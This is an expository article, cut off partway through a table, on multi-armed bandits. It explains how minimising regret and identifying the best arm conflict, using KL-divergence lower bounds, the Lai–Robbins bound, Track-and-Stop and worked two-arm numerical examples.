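# Learning which environment you are in versus earning reward: how regret and identification diverge in sequential decisions

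## The learning problem and the two ways of scoring it

When a learner has to act before it understands its surroundings, each action gives it a reward and some information about which actions yield high rewards. A hospital comparing two treatments is in this position, as is a shop trying out a new price or a program learning a game by playing it. The most informative action is often not the one with the highest reward, so a learner's score depends on whether we count the reward it collects along the way or what it knows when it stops.

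The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace it to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who was concerned about the cruelty of running a medical trial without moving patients towards the treatment that seemed to work. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied human learning with a two-levered machine similar to a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the modern form, the learner faces several options, called arms, each with its own fixed distribution of rewards. In every round it pulls one arm and sees one random reward from it, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. The set of reward distributions is called the environment, or instance, and the learner does not know which one it is in.

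In this example, two arms have Gaussian (bell-curve) rewards with standard deviation 1. Arm 1 has an average reward of 0.2 and arm 2 has an average of 0, so the gap between them, written Δ, is 0.2. The learner knows the shape and spread of the rewards but not the averages. The standard deviation is five times the gap, so when the learner tries each arm once, the worse arm gives the higher reward about 44% of the time.

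### Regret and identification

Regret is the total expected reward lost, over all rounds, against always playing the best action. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, write it in the form that most proofs use:

regret = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ]

Here Δₐ is the gap of arm a, and E[Nₐ] is the expected number of times the learner pulls it. With two arms, the regret is 0.2 times the expected number of pulls of arm 2. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that alternates between the arms has a regret of 100, while one that pulls arm 2 only 100 times has a regret of 20.

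Identification is judged by the answer the learner gives at the end, regardless of the rewards it earns along the way. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) splits the learner's strategy into a rule for choosing arms, a rule for stopping and a rule for naming the best arm. In the fixed-confidence setting, the learner is given a maximum error rate δ, say 1%, and must name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment of the class under study. The score is the expected number of pulls before it stops, called the sample complexity. In the fixed-budget setting, the number of pulls is given in advance and the score is the probability of naming the wrong arm. A looser standard, PAC (probably approximately correct), accepts any arm within ε of the best. Some slack of this kind is necessary when two arms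 tie for best, because no amount of data will separate them.

Simple regret, the expected loss from the single arm recommended at the end, lies between these measures. With two arms whose means differ by 0.2, it equals 0.2 times the probability of error, so each determines the other. With many arms they can differ more, because recommending an arm whose mean reward is 0.001 below the best counts as an error in identification but loses only 0.001 in simple regret. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that an upper bound on the error probability still gives an upper bound on simple regret, and calls simple regret the least understood measure in this part of the field.

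The appropriate score depends on how much the outcomes during learning matter. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. When the participants are severely ill, testing and treating are the same act and every wrong assignment harms someone, so the trial should minimise regret. When a cosmetics company compares formulas for a cream, it has a separate test phase in which the testers' results matter little, so only the quality of the formula it puts on sale counts.

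The choice of score also affects what a learner can achieve. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) studies learners that do not know how complex their problem is. Adapting to the unknown complexity adds a polynomial overhead when the score is regret, but only a modest one when the task is to identify the best action.

### One environment or the hardest one

A guarantee for a learner also needs to specify where it holds, and Lattimore and Szepesvári distinguish two forms. Under a worst-case (minimax) lower bound, every learner has at least a certain regret in some environment in the class. For k Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 and averages between 0 and 1, they prove that every learner has a regret of at least √((k − 1)n)/27 over n rounds in some environment, provided n is at least k − 1. The proof chooses the gap between the arms' averages based on the number of rounds. For two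 arms and 10,000 rounds it uses a gap of 0.005, which is too small to detect reliably in that time. A gap of 0.2 is much easier to detect, so the worst-case bound describes that environment poorly.

An instance-dependent bound is a lower limit on the regret of any reasonable learner in a particular environment, given that environment's gaps. The bound has to be restricted to reasonable learners because one that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret in the two-arm example, even though it learns nothing and would lose reward in every round wherever arm 2 is better. Theorists usually exclude such a learner by requiring consistency, which means that regret must grow more slowly than any power of n in every environment of the class. Whether the bound applies to a learner in one environment therefore depends on how that learner would behave in the others.

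### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Two methods for keeping regret low appear throughout this literature. One is optimism, which means playing the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. In its best-known form, upper confidence bound (UCB), the learner adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's observed average and pulls the arm with the largest total. For rewards with standard deviation 1, a common margin in round t is √(2 log t / N), where N is the number of times that arm has been pulled so far and log is the natural log. An arm that is rarely pulled keeps a wide margin, so the learner eventually tries it again. In the two-arm example, the learner mostly stops pulling arm 2 once its margin has shrunk to about the gap of 0.2. This happens at N = 50 log t, or roughly 460 pulls after 10,000 rounds.

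Thompson sampling, from the 1933 article, plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. To do this, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Suppose the learner starts with a flat prior, pulls each of two arms 50 times and observes averages 0.2 apart. The arm that looks worse still has a 16% chance of being the better one, so the learner pulls it next with that probability. If the observed difference is the same after 200 pulls of each arm, the chance falls to 2.3%. Kaufmann and colleagues list refined versions of UCB and Thompson sampling among the methods that achieve the lowest possible long-run regret in simple families of environments.

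### How evidence limits what a learner can do

To show that no learner can do better than a certain level, theorists compare the true environment, here the two-arm example ν, with an alternative ν′. In ν′, arm 1 is unchanged, but arm 2 has a mean reward slightly above 0.2, which makes it the best arm. A good learner should name arm 1 in ν and arm 2 in ν′, but it can do so only if the data it collects look different enough in the two environments.

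The measure of "different enough" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence, in log-likelihood units, that one sample gives for one distribution over another. For a reward x from arm 2, the evidence for an average of 0 against an average of 0.2 is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at x, which works out to 0.02 − 0.2x. If the true average is 0, the second term averages out and 0.02 remains. The general formula for two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ is

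KL = (difference in means)² / 2σ²

and 0.2²/2 is again 0.02. This is very little. The evidence from a single pull has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times its average, and the learner needs 100 pulls before the accumulated average catches up with the accumulated noise. Because the difference enters squared, halving it makes each pull a quarter as informative.

Rewards that are either 0 or 1 give almost the same figure as the bell curves in the two-arm example. With success rates of 50% and 60%, the KL divergence is 0.0204 per trial. For any success rates p and q, it is at least 2(p − q)², an inequality that *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses to compare its upper and lower bounds.

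The next step adds up the evidence from a whole run. The probability of any particular history is a product in which the learner's choices alternate with the rewards. The learner sees only the history, never the environment itself, so given the same past it chooses each arm with the same probability in ν and in ν′. Those factors cancel in the ratio, and one reward term per pull is left:

KL(history in ν, history in ν′) = Σₐ E[Nₐ] · KL(arm a in ν, arm a in ν′)

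with the expected pulls taken in ν. This is the divergence decomposition. It holds for every method of choosing arms, however elaborate, and Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, states it as an exact identity even when the learner decides for itself when to stop, so long as the expected stopping time is finite. Its most important feature is a zero. Arm 1 is the same in ν and ν′, so its term vanishes, and a million pulls of arm 1 leave the two environments exactly as hard to tell apart as they were at the start. Only pulls of arm 2 help.

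One more fact turns this total into a limit on behaviour. Nothing that the learner computes from its history can separate the environments better than the history itself does. Take the event that the learner names arm 1, with probability p in ν and q in ν′. The total evidence must then be at least

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Kaufmann and colleagues proved this for learners that choose their own stopping time, and Garivier and colleagues give a short proof that covers any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of pulls that an arm receives. The argument goes by the name of change of measure, because it evaluates the same event under two probability laws.

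A maximum error rate sets a minimum number of pulls. If the learner may err with probability at most δ in either environment, then p is at least 1 − δ and q is at most δ, and Kaufmann and colleagues simplify the resulting requirement to log(1/(2.4δ)). At δ = 1%, that is 3.73 units of evidence. At 0.02 units per pull, the learner must pull arm 2 at least 187 times on average. The minimum is about 106 pulls at 5% and 302 at 0.1%, and each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 115 pulls. The simplification loosens the bound a little, since the exact value of kl(0.99, 0.01) is 4.50, which would raise the minimum at 1% from 187 to 225.

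Even 187 pulls are not enough, because ν′ is only one of many rivals. In another, both averages move close to 0.1, just far enough to reverse their order. Each arm shifts by only about 0.1, so a pull of either yields 0.005 units, and reaching the same 3.73 units takes 746 pulls in total. A learner has to collect enough evidence against every environment in which its answer would be wrong, so the strongest bounds come from finding the rival that is hardest to rule out.

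The inequality also gives a lower bound on the error probabilities for a given number of pulls. Lattimore and Szepesvári mostly use Bretagnolle and Huber's version, in which the error probabilities in the two environments sum to at least ½ exp(−evidence). Fifty pulls of arm 2 give one unit of evidence, so the two probabilities sum to at least 0.18. The learner is therefore wrong at least 9% of the time in one of the environments, whatever rule it uses to pick a winner.

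The same argument gives regret bounds, although nobody sets an error rate. A learner with low regret in every environment must pull arm 2 rarely in ν and almost always in ν′. Pulling the wrong arm for half of n rounds adds regret proportional to n, so the probability of doing so must shrink nearly as fast as 1/n, which takes about log n units of evidence. At 0.02 units per pull, that is 50 log n pulls of arm 2, the same count as the UCB margin gave. At 10,000 rounds, this would be 460 pulls and a regret of 92.

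This last result, which goes back to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins in 1985, describes very long runs and is unreliable for short ones. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling 500 times on a problem with six arms and success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below the Lai-Robbins lower bound unless the run was extremely long. On published data, including movie ratings, Balsubramani found that algorithms that are optimal in the long run had regret below this bound at every horizon tested. The finite inequalities in the preceding paragraphs also hold for short runs.

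Balsubramani also shows that the classical limits for regret, sequential tests, identification and Markov decision processes (problems in which actions change the learner's situation as well as earning a reward) follow from these same steps. This is still the standard way to prove new results. For example, *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) proves a lower bound for Gaussian arms by multiplying the expected number of pulls by the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², as above.

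### Goodhart's law

By the decomposition, each pull of arm 2 in the two-arm example adds 0.2 to the regret and yields 0.02 units of evidence against ν′, so each unit of evidence comes with ten units of regret. A learner needs 3.73 units of evidence for a 1% error rate, and therefore incurs a regret of at least 37. If it keeps its regret to 20, it gets only two units and will name the wrong arm at least 3.4% of the time in at least one of ν and ν′.

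But low regret usually means that the learner has found the better arm. Bubeck and colleagues point out that if the learner recommends an arm drawn at random from the record of its past pulls, the expected simple regret equals the regret per round. A regret of 20 over 1,000 rounds therefore guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.02 from the final recommendation.

A calculation with fixed schedules shows that both things are true. In this calculation, the learner makes 1,000 pulls in the two-arm example and then names the arm with the higher observed average.

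| Pulls of arm 1 (better) | Pulls of arm 2 (worse) | Regret | Chance of naming the wrong arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 180 | 2.9% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 0.08% |
| 900 | 100 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 990 | 10 | 2 | 26% |

As regret falls from 180 to 100, the learner's final answer becomes more accurate. Below 100 it becomes less accurate, and at a regret of 2 the learner has earned almost all the available reward but its final answer is wrong about a quarter of the time. Real learners adapt their schedule as they go, which changes the numbers, but the decomposition still applies to them.

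This resembles Goodhart's law, often stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* as saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. They distinguish four mechanisms, and the closest here is the extremal one, in which pushing a measure to extreme values leads into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Reward earned while learning is a usable sign of knowledge across ordinary learners, but it fails for those that optimise it hard, because they stop making the pulls that produced the knowledge.

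The name is an analogy, and it fits only where somebody treats reward as a sign of knowledge. In a drug trial with severely ill patients, reward is the goal itself, so a learner that served them well has not failed if it ends up unsure about the inferior drug. Bandit papers generally refer instead to a trade-off between regret and identification. Bubeck and colleagues describe it as a variation on the familiar tension between exploring and exploiting. They add that this tension remains even when only the final answer counts, because a learner that explores efficiently still has to use past rewards to decide which arms to pull more often.

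## A fixed number of trials followed by one recommendation

The cosmetics company has a fixed number of trials and makes one recommendation at the end. In the fixed schedules above, reducing the number of pulls of the worse arm first made the final recommendation more accurate, then less accurate. Whether this happens in general depends on how rarely a low-regret learner pulls the worse arms and how those rare pulls affect its recommendation.

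### The Lai–Robbins bound

Herbert Robbins posed the regret problem in 1952 and gave a rule whose regret per round falls to zero. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), nobody knew the smallest achievable regret until Lai and Robbins found it in 1985, together with a rule that attains it. They proved that over a long run of n rounds, a consistent learner pulls each worse arm a at least about

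log n / KL(arm a, best mean)

times. The KL divergence here compares arm a with an arm of the same type whose mean equals that of the best arm. Multiplying each count by the arm's gap and adding up gives the lower bound on regret.

The change-of-measure argument gives this in a few lines. Garivier and colleagues apply it to the share of rounds that the learner spends on arm a. Call the expected share z in the true environment ν, and z′ in a rival ν′ where arm a has a mean slightly above the best and nothing else differs. For a consistent learner, z must shrink towards zero, because arm a costs reward in ν. In ν′, every pull of another arm costs reward, so 1 − z′ must shrink at least as fast as nᵖ⁻¹ for every positive p, up to a constant. The evidence against ν′, which is E[Nₐ] times the KL divergence of one pull, must be at least kl(z, z′), and a standard lower bound on kl then gives

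E[Nₐ] · KL ≥ (1 − z) · (1 − p) · log n − constant

As n grows, z and the constant become negligible. Since p can be as small as we like, log n remains. Moving the mean of arm a in ν′ down towards the best mean then gives the stated bound. The derivation assumes that ν′ is a possible environment. If the learner knew that the arms' means were linked, pulling one arm could give information about another, and the bound would change.

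For Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 and a gap of Δ, the bound is 2 log n / Δ² pulls of a worse arm and a regret of 2 log n / Δ. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the pulls and doubles the regret. Because the pulls grow only logarithmically, a learner with the lowest possible long-run regret spends a shrinking share of its rounds on comparison. With a gap of 0.2, it pulls the worse arm about 460 times in 10,000 rounds (4.6%) and about 576 times in 100,000 rounds (0.6%).

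### Low regret as a guarantee

If the learner recommends an arm drawn at random from its past pulls, the expected loss of the recommendation is the sum of Δₐ · E[Nₐ]/n, or regret divided by n. Low regret therefore guarantees a low expected loss. With a regret of 92 over 10,000 rounds, the learner recommends the worse arm 4.6% of the time, for an average loss of 0.0092. In reinforcement learning, the learner can draw a whole policy from its record in the same way.

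This rule uses only the pull counts. A learner that names the arm with the higher observed average also uses the rewards and errs far less often, about 14 times in a million if we treat the 460 pulls as fixed in advance. The conversion shows that low regret is enough for a fairly good recommendation, but it doesn't show whether more exploration would have produced a better one.

### Why lower regret limits accuracy

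Bubeck and colleagues proved a bound in the opposite direction. It concerns Bernoulli arms, which return 1 with a fixed success rate and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a learner's regret is at most C · ε(n) in every such environment, where ε is some function of the number of rounds and the constant C may depend on the environment. Take any three or more success rates, all different and none equal to 1. Then there is a constant D, and an assignment of those rates to the arms, for which

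simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · exp(−D · ε(n))

with Δ the gap between the two best arms. The bound holds for every way of choosing the recommendation. The smaller the regret guarantee ε(n), the larger this minimum loss.

The proof uses runs in which the best and worst arms both return only zeros. If the arms have success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, for example, a run of zeros from the 60% arm becomes less likely with every pull, so its probability depends on how many times the learner pulls that arm.

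The regret guarantee limits how long that is. Consider an environment where this arm really has a success rate of zero and the 50% arm is therefore the best. Each pull of the dead arm now costs 0.5, so the guarantee allows at most 2C · ε(n) expected pulls of it. As long as it has seen only zeros, the learner cannot distinguish a dead arm from an unlucky 60% arm, and it treats both alike. The chance that the 60% arm returns only zeros is therefore at least 0.4 to the power 2C · ε(n). (The number of pulls is random, but by Jensen's inequality this can only raise the probability.)

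The same reasoning applies to the 40% arm. Once the 60% arm appears to give no reward, the 50% arm is the best available, and each pull of the 40% arm adds 0.1 to the regret. The learner can therefore pull the 40% arm at most 10C · ε(n) times in expectation, so the chance that this arm also returns only zeros is at least 0.6 to the power 10C · ε(n).

After such a run, the records of the best and worst arms look identical, so swapping the two arms' positions leaves the distribution of the learner's data unchanged. Averaged over the two placements, the learner recommends the best arm at most half the time, and each failure gives a regret of at least 0.1. Multiplying 1/2 and 0.1 by the probability of such a run gives a simple regret of at least 0.05 · exp(−6.9 · C · ε(n)) for some ordering of the arms.

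The proof requires a third arm because the regret guarantee limits pulls of a dead arm only if some other arm has a higher success rate. It requires success rates below 1 because an arm that always succeeds never returns a zero, so the unlucky run could not happen. The result is stated for at least one ordering of the arms, rather than all of them, because a learner that always pulls and recommends arm 1 makes no mistakes when arm 1 is the best.

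The bound is numerically very weak. With the three rates above and a regret guarantee of 10, it gives a minimum loss of about 4 × 10⁻³², and Bubeck and colleagues advise reading it as a result about long runs. It is useful because it limits how fast the loss can fall. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* restates it as a minimum simple regret of exp(−C · regret), and concludes that recommending well requires different algorithms.

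### Polynomial and exponential decay

The best learners have regret of order log n. Putting ε(n) = log n into the bound turns exp(−D log n) into n⁻ᴰ, so their simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. Equal sampling does better in the long run, because its simple regret falls exponentially. With k arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Bubeck and colleagues show that it is at most the sum of Δₐ · exp(−Δₐ² · n/k) over the worse arms (with n/k rounded down). No learner can improve on an exponential rate, because regret never exceeds n and so the bound never falls below exp(−Dn).

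The difference arises because a low-regret learner soon stops testing an arm that starts badly. If such an arm gets only about log n pulls, the chance that bad luck lasts through all of them is exponentially small in log n, so it shrinks only polynomially in n. When every arm gets a constant share of the rounds, the bad luck must last for a number of pulls proportional to n, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially in n. The shares need not be equal. Successive Rejects, which drops one arm after each of k − 1 phases, also achieves exponential decay and uses fewer pulls on clearly poor arms.

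UCB can be tuned to trade one aim against the other. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues study, the margin for uncertainty is √(α log t / N), so a larger α means more exploration. If the learner recommends its most-pulled arm, their upper bound on simple regret falls as n⁻² for α = 2 and as n⁻⁴ for α = 3, once n is large enough. This decay remains polynomial for any fixed α. Their bound on regret grows roughly in proportion to α.

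The table shows the size of the effect in the two-arm Gaussian example. It compares equal sampling with a schedule that gives the worse arm 50 log n pulls, the Lai–Robbins count. As before, both schedules fix the pull counts in advance, and the learner recommends the arm with the higher average.

| Rounds | Regret, equal sampling | Chance of error | Regret, 50 log n pulls of the worse arm | Chance of error |
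|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.08% | 69 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 92 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 9 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 115 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 1,000 rounds the two schedules hardly differ. Increasing the number of rounds from 10,000 to 100,000 divides the low-regret schedule's error by 16, but reduces the error of equal sampling by almost 200 orders of magnitude.

At 10,000 rounds, equal sampling incurs 908 more regret. In return, its extra accuracy avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 3 millionths of a unit of reward, each time someone uses the recommended arm. The arm would have to be used more than 300 million times to make up for the extra regret. The theorem establishes a real conflict between the two scores, but in an easy environment such as this one, both schedules are already accurate enough for most purposes.

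### Short runs and hard environments

In shorter runs the ranking can reverse. Bubeck and colleagues compared equal sampling with UCB at α = 2 on two simulated problems, each with 20 Bernoulli arms, using 40 to 200 rounds per run and averaging over 10,000 runs. In one problem, 19 arms had a success rate of 50% and the best had 66%. In the other, 18 arms had a rate of 10%, one had 50% and the best had 90%. Neither method was clearly better up to about 80 rounds, but beyond that UCB gave better recommendations in both problems.

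The number of arms explains this. After 200 rounds, equal sampling has given each arm only ten pulls, and in the second problem 90% of all pulls have gone to arms with a success rate of 10%. UCB moves quickly to the few arms that could be the best, which are also the ones the learner most needs to compare. The exponential guarantee for equal sampling is still weak after 200 rounds, because with a gap of 0.16 and 20 arms its exponent Δ² · n/k is only 0.26. The first problem is so hard that no method did well on it. Simple regret stayed between roughly 0.11 and 0.15, while picking an arm at random would give 0.152.

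These simulations never reach the long runs where equal sampling wins because, as Bubeck and colleagues explain, simple regret in that range is often below computer precision. They also found that recommending the arm with the highest average worked better in practice than recommending the most-pulled arm, although they proved a stronger guarantee for UCB when it recommends the most-pulled arm. The theory's ranking of the methods is therefore correct for very long runs but a poor guide to choosing one for a few hundred trials.

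Worst-case rates show no conflict between earning reward and identifying the best arm. For rewards between 0 and 1, every learner has a simple regret of at least √(k/n)/20 in some environment. Equal sampling comes within a factor of about √(log k) of this rate, and UCB within a factor of about √(log n). Both methods can be nearly optimal because the hardest environment changes with n. In the two-arm Gaussian problem with 10,000 rounds, equal sampling does worst when the gap is about 0.015. At that gap, it recommends the wrong arm 23% of the time, and its simple regret is 0.0034.

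With gaps of order 1/√n, a run yields about the same amount of evidence however large n is. Every learner has regret of order √n in some such environment, and dividing that by n gives 1/√n, which is already the best possible rate for the recommendation. Extra exploration has the theorem's exponential advantage only when the environment stays fixed and n grows until the gaps are easy to detect.

### The regret needed for a given error probability

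The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues leaves its constants unspecified. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021) work them out in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where lowering either regret or the error probability would raise the other. Their motivating example is a company that can run 1,000 tests on ten vaccine designs and wants to find the best design while protecting the people tested.

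They consider all environments with k arms in which the smallest gap is at least Δ and no arm's rewards have a variance above V. If a learner's error probability is at most ¼ exp(−φ) in every one of them, then in at least one of them

regret ≥ φ · (k − 1) · V / (2Δ)

For two Gaussian arms, this follows from the evidence inequality. In a rival environment, the worse arm's mean is higher by 2Δ, which makes it the better arm by Δ. Each pull of that arm yields (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² units of evidence. The errors in the two environments sum to at least ½ exp(−evidence), and by assumption to at most ½ exp(−φ), so the learner needs at least φ/(2Δ²) pulls of that arm, each of which adds Δ to the regret in the original environment.

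With a gap of 0.2 and a variance of 1, the bound is 2.5φ. An error probability of 10⁻⁵ then requires a regret of at least 25 in some environment, and 10⁻²³ requires at least 129. Each tenfold reduction in the error probability adds 5.8 to the required regret. The schedules in the table have regrets of 92 and 1,000 at similar error levels, so the bound does not rule out learners with much lower regret. It does establish that an error probability that falls exponentially in n requires regret proportional to n, and that logarithmic regret allows the error probability to fall only polynomially.

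Zhong and colleagues also give an algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB, whose parameter γ controls this trade-off. It is a form of UCB in which a smaller γ widens the margins, so the algorithm explores more. At γ = (log n)/n, its regret grows as log n. With a much smaller γ, its error probability falls exponentially in n. When all the worse arms have the same gap, its regret matches the lower bound up to constants and a small logarithmic term.

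But those constants are large. In the two-arm example with 10,000 rounds, the exponent in the algorithm's error guarantee is only about 1.4, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful. The theory describes how the trade-off scales, but it is little help in predicting how a particular trial of this size would turn out.

Zhong and colleagues tested BoBW-lil'UCB against UCBα, a 2019 method whose stopping time is not fixed in advance. They used 64 Bernoulli arms with gaps of 0.05 or 0.1, simulated ratings for 22 films based on the MovieLens collection, and simulated measurements of how strongly 109 compounds inhibit an enzyme. With 10,000 trials per setting, BoBW-lil'UCB named the wrong arm less than 1% of the time, and had lower regret over a shorter run than UCBα. In the Bernoulli problems, its regret fell as γ rose, as the theory predicts.

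Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot be entirely fair. UCBα keeps sampling until it can guarantee an error probability of at most 1%, whereas BoBW-lil'UCB stops at a preset round and its 1% is an observed error rate. The main results also keep the error rate below 1% in every setting, so they show the reduction in regret much more clearly than the accompanying loss of accuracy.

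### Regret below the long-run limit

The calculations for low-regret learners assumed that they make the Lai–Robbins number of pulls, but in practice the best ones make fewer. The formula can fit an ordinary run badly, as it does for the six-arm problem on which Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling. The arms' success rates are 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. The KL divergence between 4% and 5% is only 0.0011, so at 10,000 rounds the formula gives about 8,200 pulls of the 4% arm alone. For the five worse arms together, it gives about 10,100 pulls, which is more than the number of rounds.

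Garivier and colleagues show that regret grows almost linearly at first, then goes through a transition as differences between the arms become detectable, and grows logarithmically only once the learner knows every arm well. With many arms, an application may end before the logarithmic phase begins.

In October 2026, Balsubramani measured the discrepancy on the ten most-rated films in a MovieLens dataset. Each pull drew a rating of one film, and the reward was 1 if the rating was at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, the algorithms that are optimal in the long run had between 53% and 81% of the regret that the Lai–Robbins formula gives. When the reward was the star rating itself, the two algorithms that are optimal for that case had 61% to 66%. But UCB1, a standard version of UCB with wider margins, had four times the formula's value on the first task.

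Balsubramani traced the shortfall to the step of the Lai–Robbins proof that uses consistency to assume the learner would hardly ever neglect arm a in the rival environment where arm a is best. Real learners do neglect it at these horizons. In one test with 3,000 rounds, where the best arm's success rate was only one percentage point above the next, Thompson sampling gave the best arm no more than half of the pulls in 35% of runs. A learner that makes such mistakes needs less evidence than the formula assumes. Bounds that use the learner's actual behaviour avoid this problem but are loose, accounting for only 16% to 37% of the algorithms' pulls on the film task.

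Fewer pulls lower regret but make the recommendation even less reliable. In the two-arm example, a learner that made 60% of the 460 pulls would have a regret of 55 instead of 92. With the counts again fixed in advance, its chance of naming the wrong arm would rise from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly forty times as high.

Balsubramani found the same pattern in two problems where actions also change the learner's situation. In a textbook machine-maintenance problem, two of three algorithms stayed below the long-run limit for all 100,000 steps. In a model of when to replace bus engines, fitted to data from a real fleet, the best algorithm's regret was 28% of the limit after a million steps, and it found the right replacement mileage in all 500 runs. But a fixed policy that always replaces the engine one mileage band too late also stays below the limit for the first 790,000 steps. Over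 that period, regret below the supposed minimum does not show that the learner has found the best policy.

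## Stopping as soon as the best option is known

With a fixed number of trials, a learner may finish with too little evidence or carry on long after the answer is clear. In the fixed-confidence setting, it stops as soon as it can guarantee that its probability of error is at most δ, so it uses more samples in harder environments. It then has two quantities to keep low, the number of samples and the regret it incurs while collecting them.

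### The characteristic time

The change-of-measure argument implies that such a learner needs at least kl(δ, 1 − δ) units of evidence against each rival environment in which a different arm is best. This is 4.50 at δ = 1% and approaches log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. Kaufmann and colleagues had derived the strongest bound this gives for two arms. Garivier and Kaufmann extended it to any number of arms in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) by considering all the rival environments at once.

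Let wₐ be the share of pulls that arm a receives. An average pull then yields Σₐ wₐ · KL(arm a in ν, arm a in ν′) units of evidence against the rival ν′, and the hardest rival to rule out is the one that makes this sum smallest. The best shares make that smallest sum as large as possible:

1/T* = max over shares w of [ min over rivals ν′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(arm a in ν, arm a in ν′) ]

The expected number of samples is then at least T* · kl(δ, 1 − δ), whatever method the learner uses.

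Garivier and Kaufmann call T* the characteristic time. The formula describes a game in which the learner announces how it will divide its pulls, and an opponent then picks the environment that this division takes longest to rule out. The opponent's best choice moves only the means of the best arm and one challenger, setting both to a common value between their true means. The learner's best division makes every challenger equally hard to rule out, because extra evidence against one would not let the learner stop sooner.

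These shares rarely have a simple formula, but a computer finds them quickly. For four treatments with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, they are 41.7%, 39.0%, 13.6% and 5.7%. In the two-arm Gaussian example, the best division is equal and T* is 200, so a learner with a 1% error rate needs at least 901 samples on average. (The earlier figure of 746 came from the looser requirement log(1/(2.4δ)).)

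### Track-and-Stop

A learner cannot adopt the best shares from the start, because they depend on the means it is trying to learn. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the shares in each round by treating the averages observed so far as the true means, then pulls the arm furthest behind its estimated share. An arm with unusually low early rewards might then get too few pulls to correct its average, so the algorithm also pulls any arm that has had fewer than roughly √t pulls after t rounds. The fraction of pulls that are forced in this way approaches zero as t grows.

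To decide when to stop, the algorithm finds the environment that fits the data best, and then the best-fitting environment in which some other arm is at least as good as the current leader. The log of the ratio of their likelihoods measures the evidence for the leader. For two Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1, it is

Z = N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂) · (difference in observed averages)² / 2

The algorithm stops once Z passes a threshold somewhat above log(1/δ). The threshold must be higher than log(1/δ) because the learner checks after every pull, and each check is another chance to stop with the wrong answer. For k arms with rewards of 0 or 1, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a threshold of log(2t(k − 1)/δ) after t pulls keeps the error rate below δ, however the learner chooses arms. With this threshold, the expected number of pulls divided by log(1/δ) tends to T* as δ goes to zero, so Track-and-Stop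 matches the lower bound to leading order.

At ordinary error rates, the margin adds many samples. For two treatments with success rates of 50% and 60%, the leading-order formula gives about 910 samples at δ = 1%, but the evidence reaches the proven threshold only after about 2,600.

Garivier and Kaufmann simulated the four treatments above at δ = 10%. Track-and-Stop used 4,052 samples on average, compared with a lower bound of about 1,740. Two earlier methods, KL-LUCB and KL-Racing, used 8,437 and 9,590. A racing method, which samples all surviving arms equally and drops the losers, used 4,516 with the new stopping rule, so most of the improvement in this problem came from better stopping. How pulls were divided among the arms mattered more in a problem with success rates of 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%. There, the same racing method used 3,078 samples and Track-and-Stop used 1,406.

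### Trading samples against regret

The characteristic time counts every pull equally, but only pulls of worse arms add to regret. The stopping rule is valid however the pulls are divided, so the learner can pull the better arm more often.

Take two Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 and a gap of Δ, and let the learner give a share β of its pulls, the exploitation rate, to the better arm. The hardest rival puts both arms at the weighted average of their means. The better arm moves down by (1 − β)Δ and the worse arm moves up by βΔ, so an average pull yields

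β · (1 − β)²Δ²/2 + (1 − β) · β²Δ²/2 = β(1 − β)Δ²/2

units of evidence. The learner needs log(1/δ) units to leading order, and a fraction 1 − β of its pulls cost Δ each. This gives

samples = 2/(β(1 − β)Δ²) · log(1/δ)

regret = 2/(βΔ) · log(1/δ)

The table applies these formulas to the running example, with Δ = 0.2 and δ = 1%.

| Share of pulls to the better arm (β) | Samples | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret |
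|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,558 | 2,303 | 461 |
| 0.5 | 921 | 461 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 2,558 | 256 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 23,258 | 233 | 46.5 |

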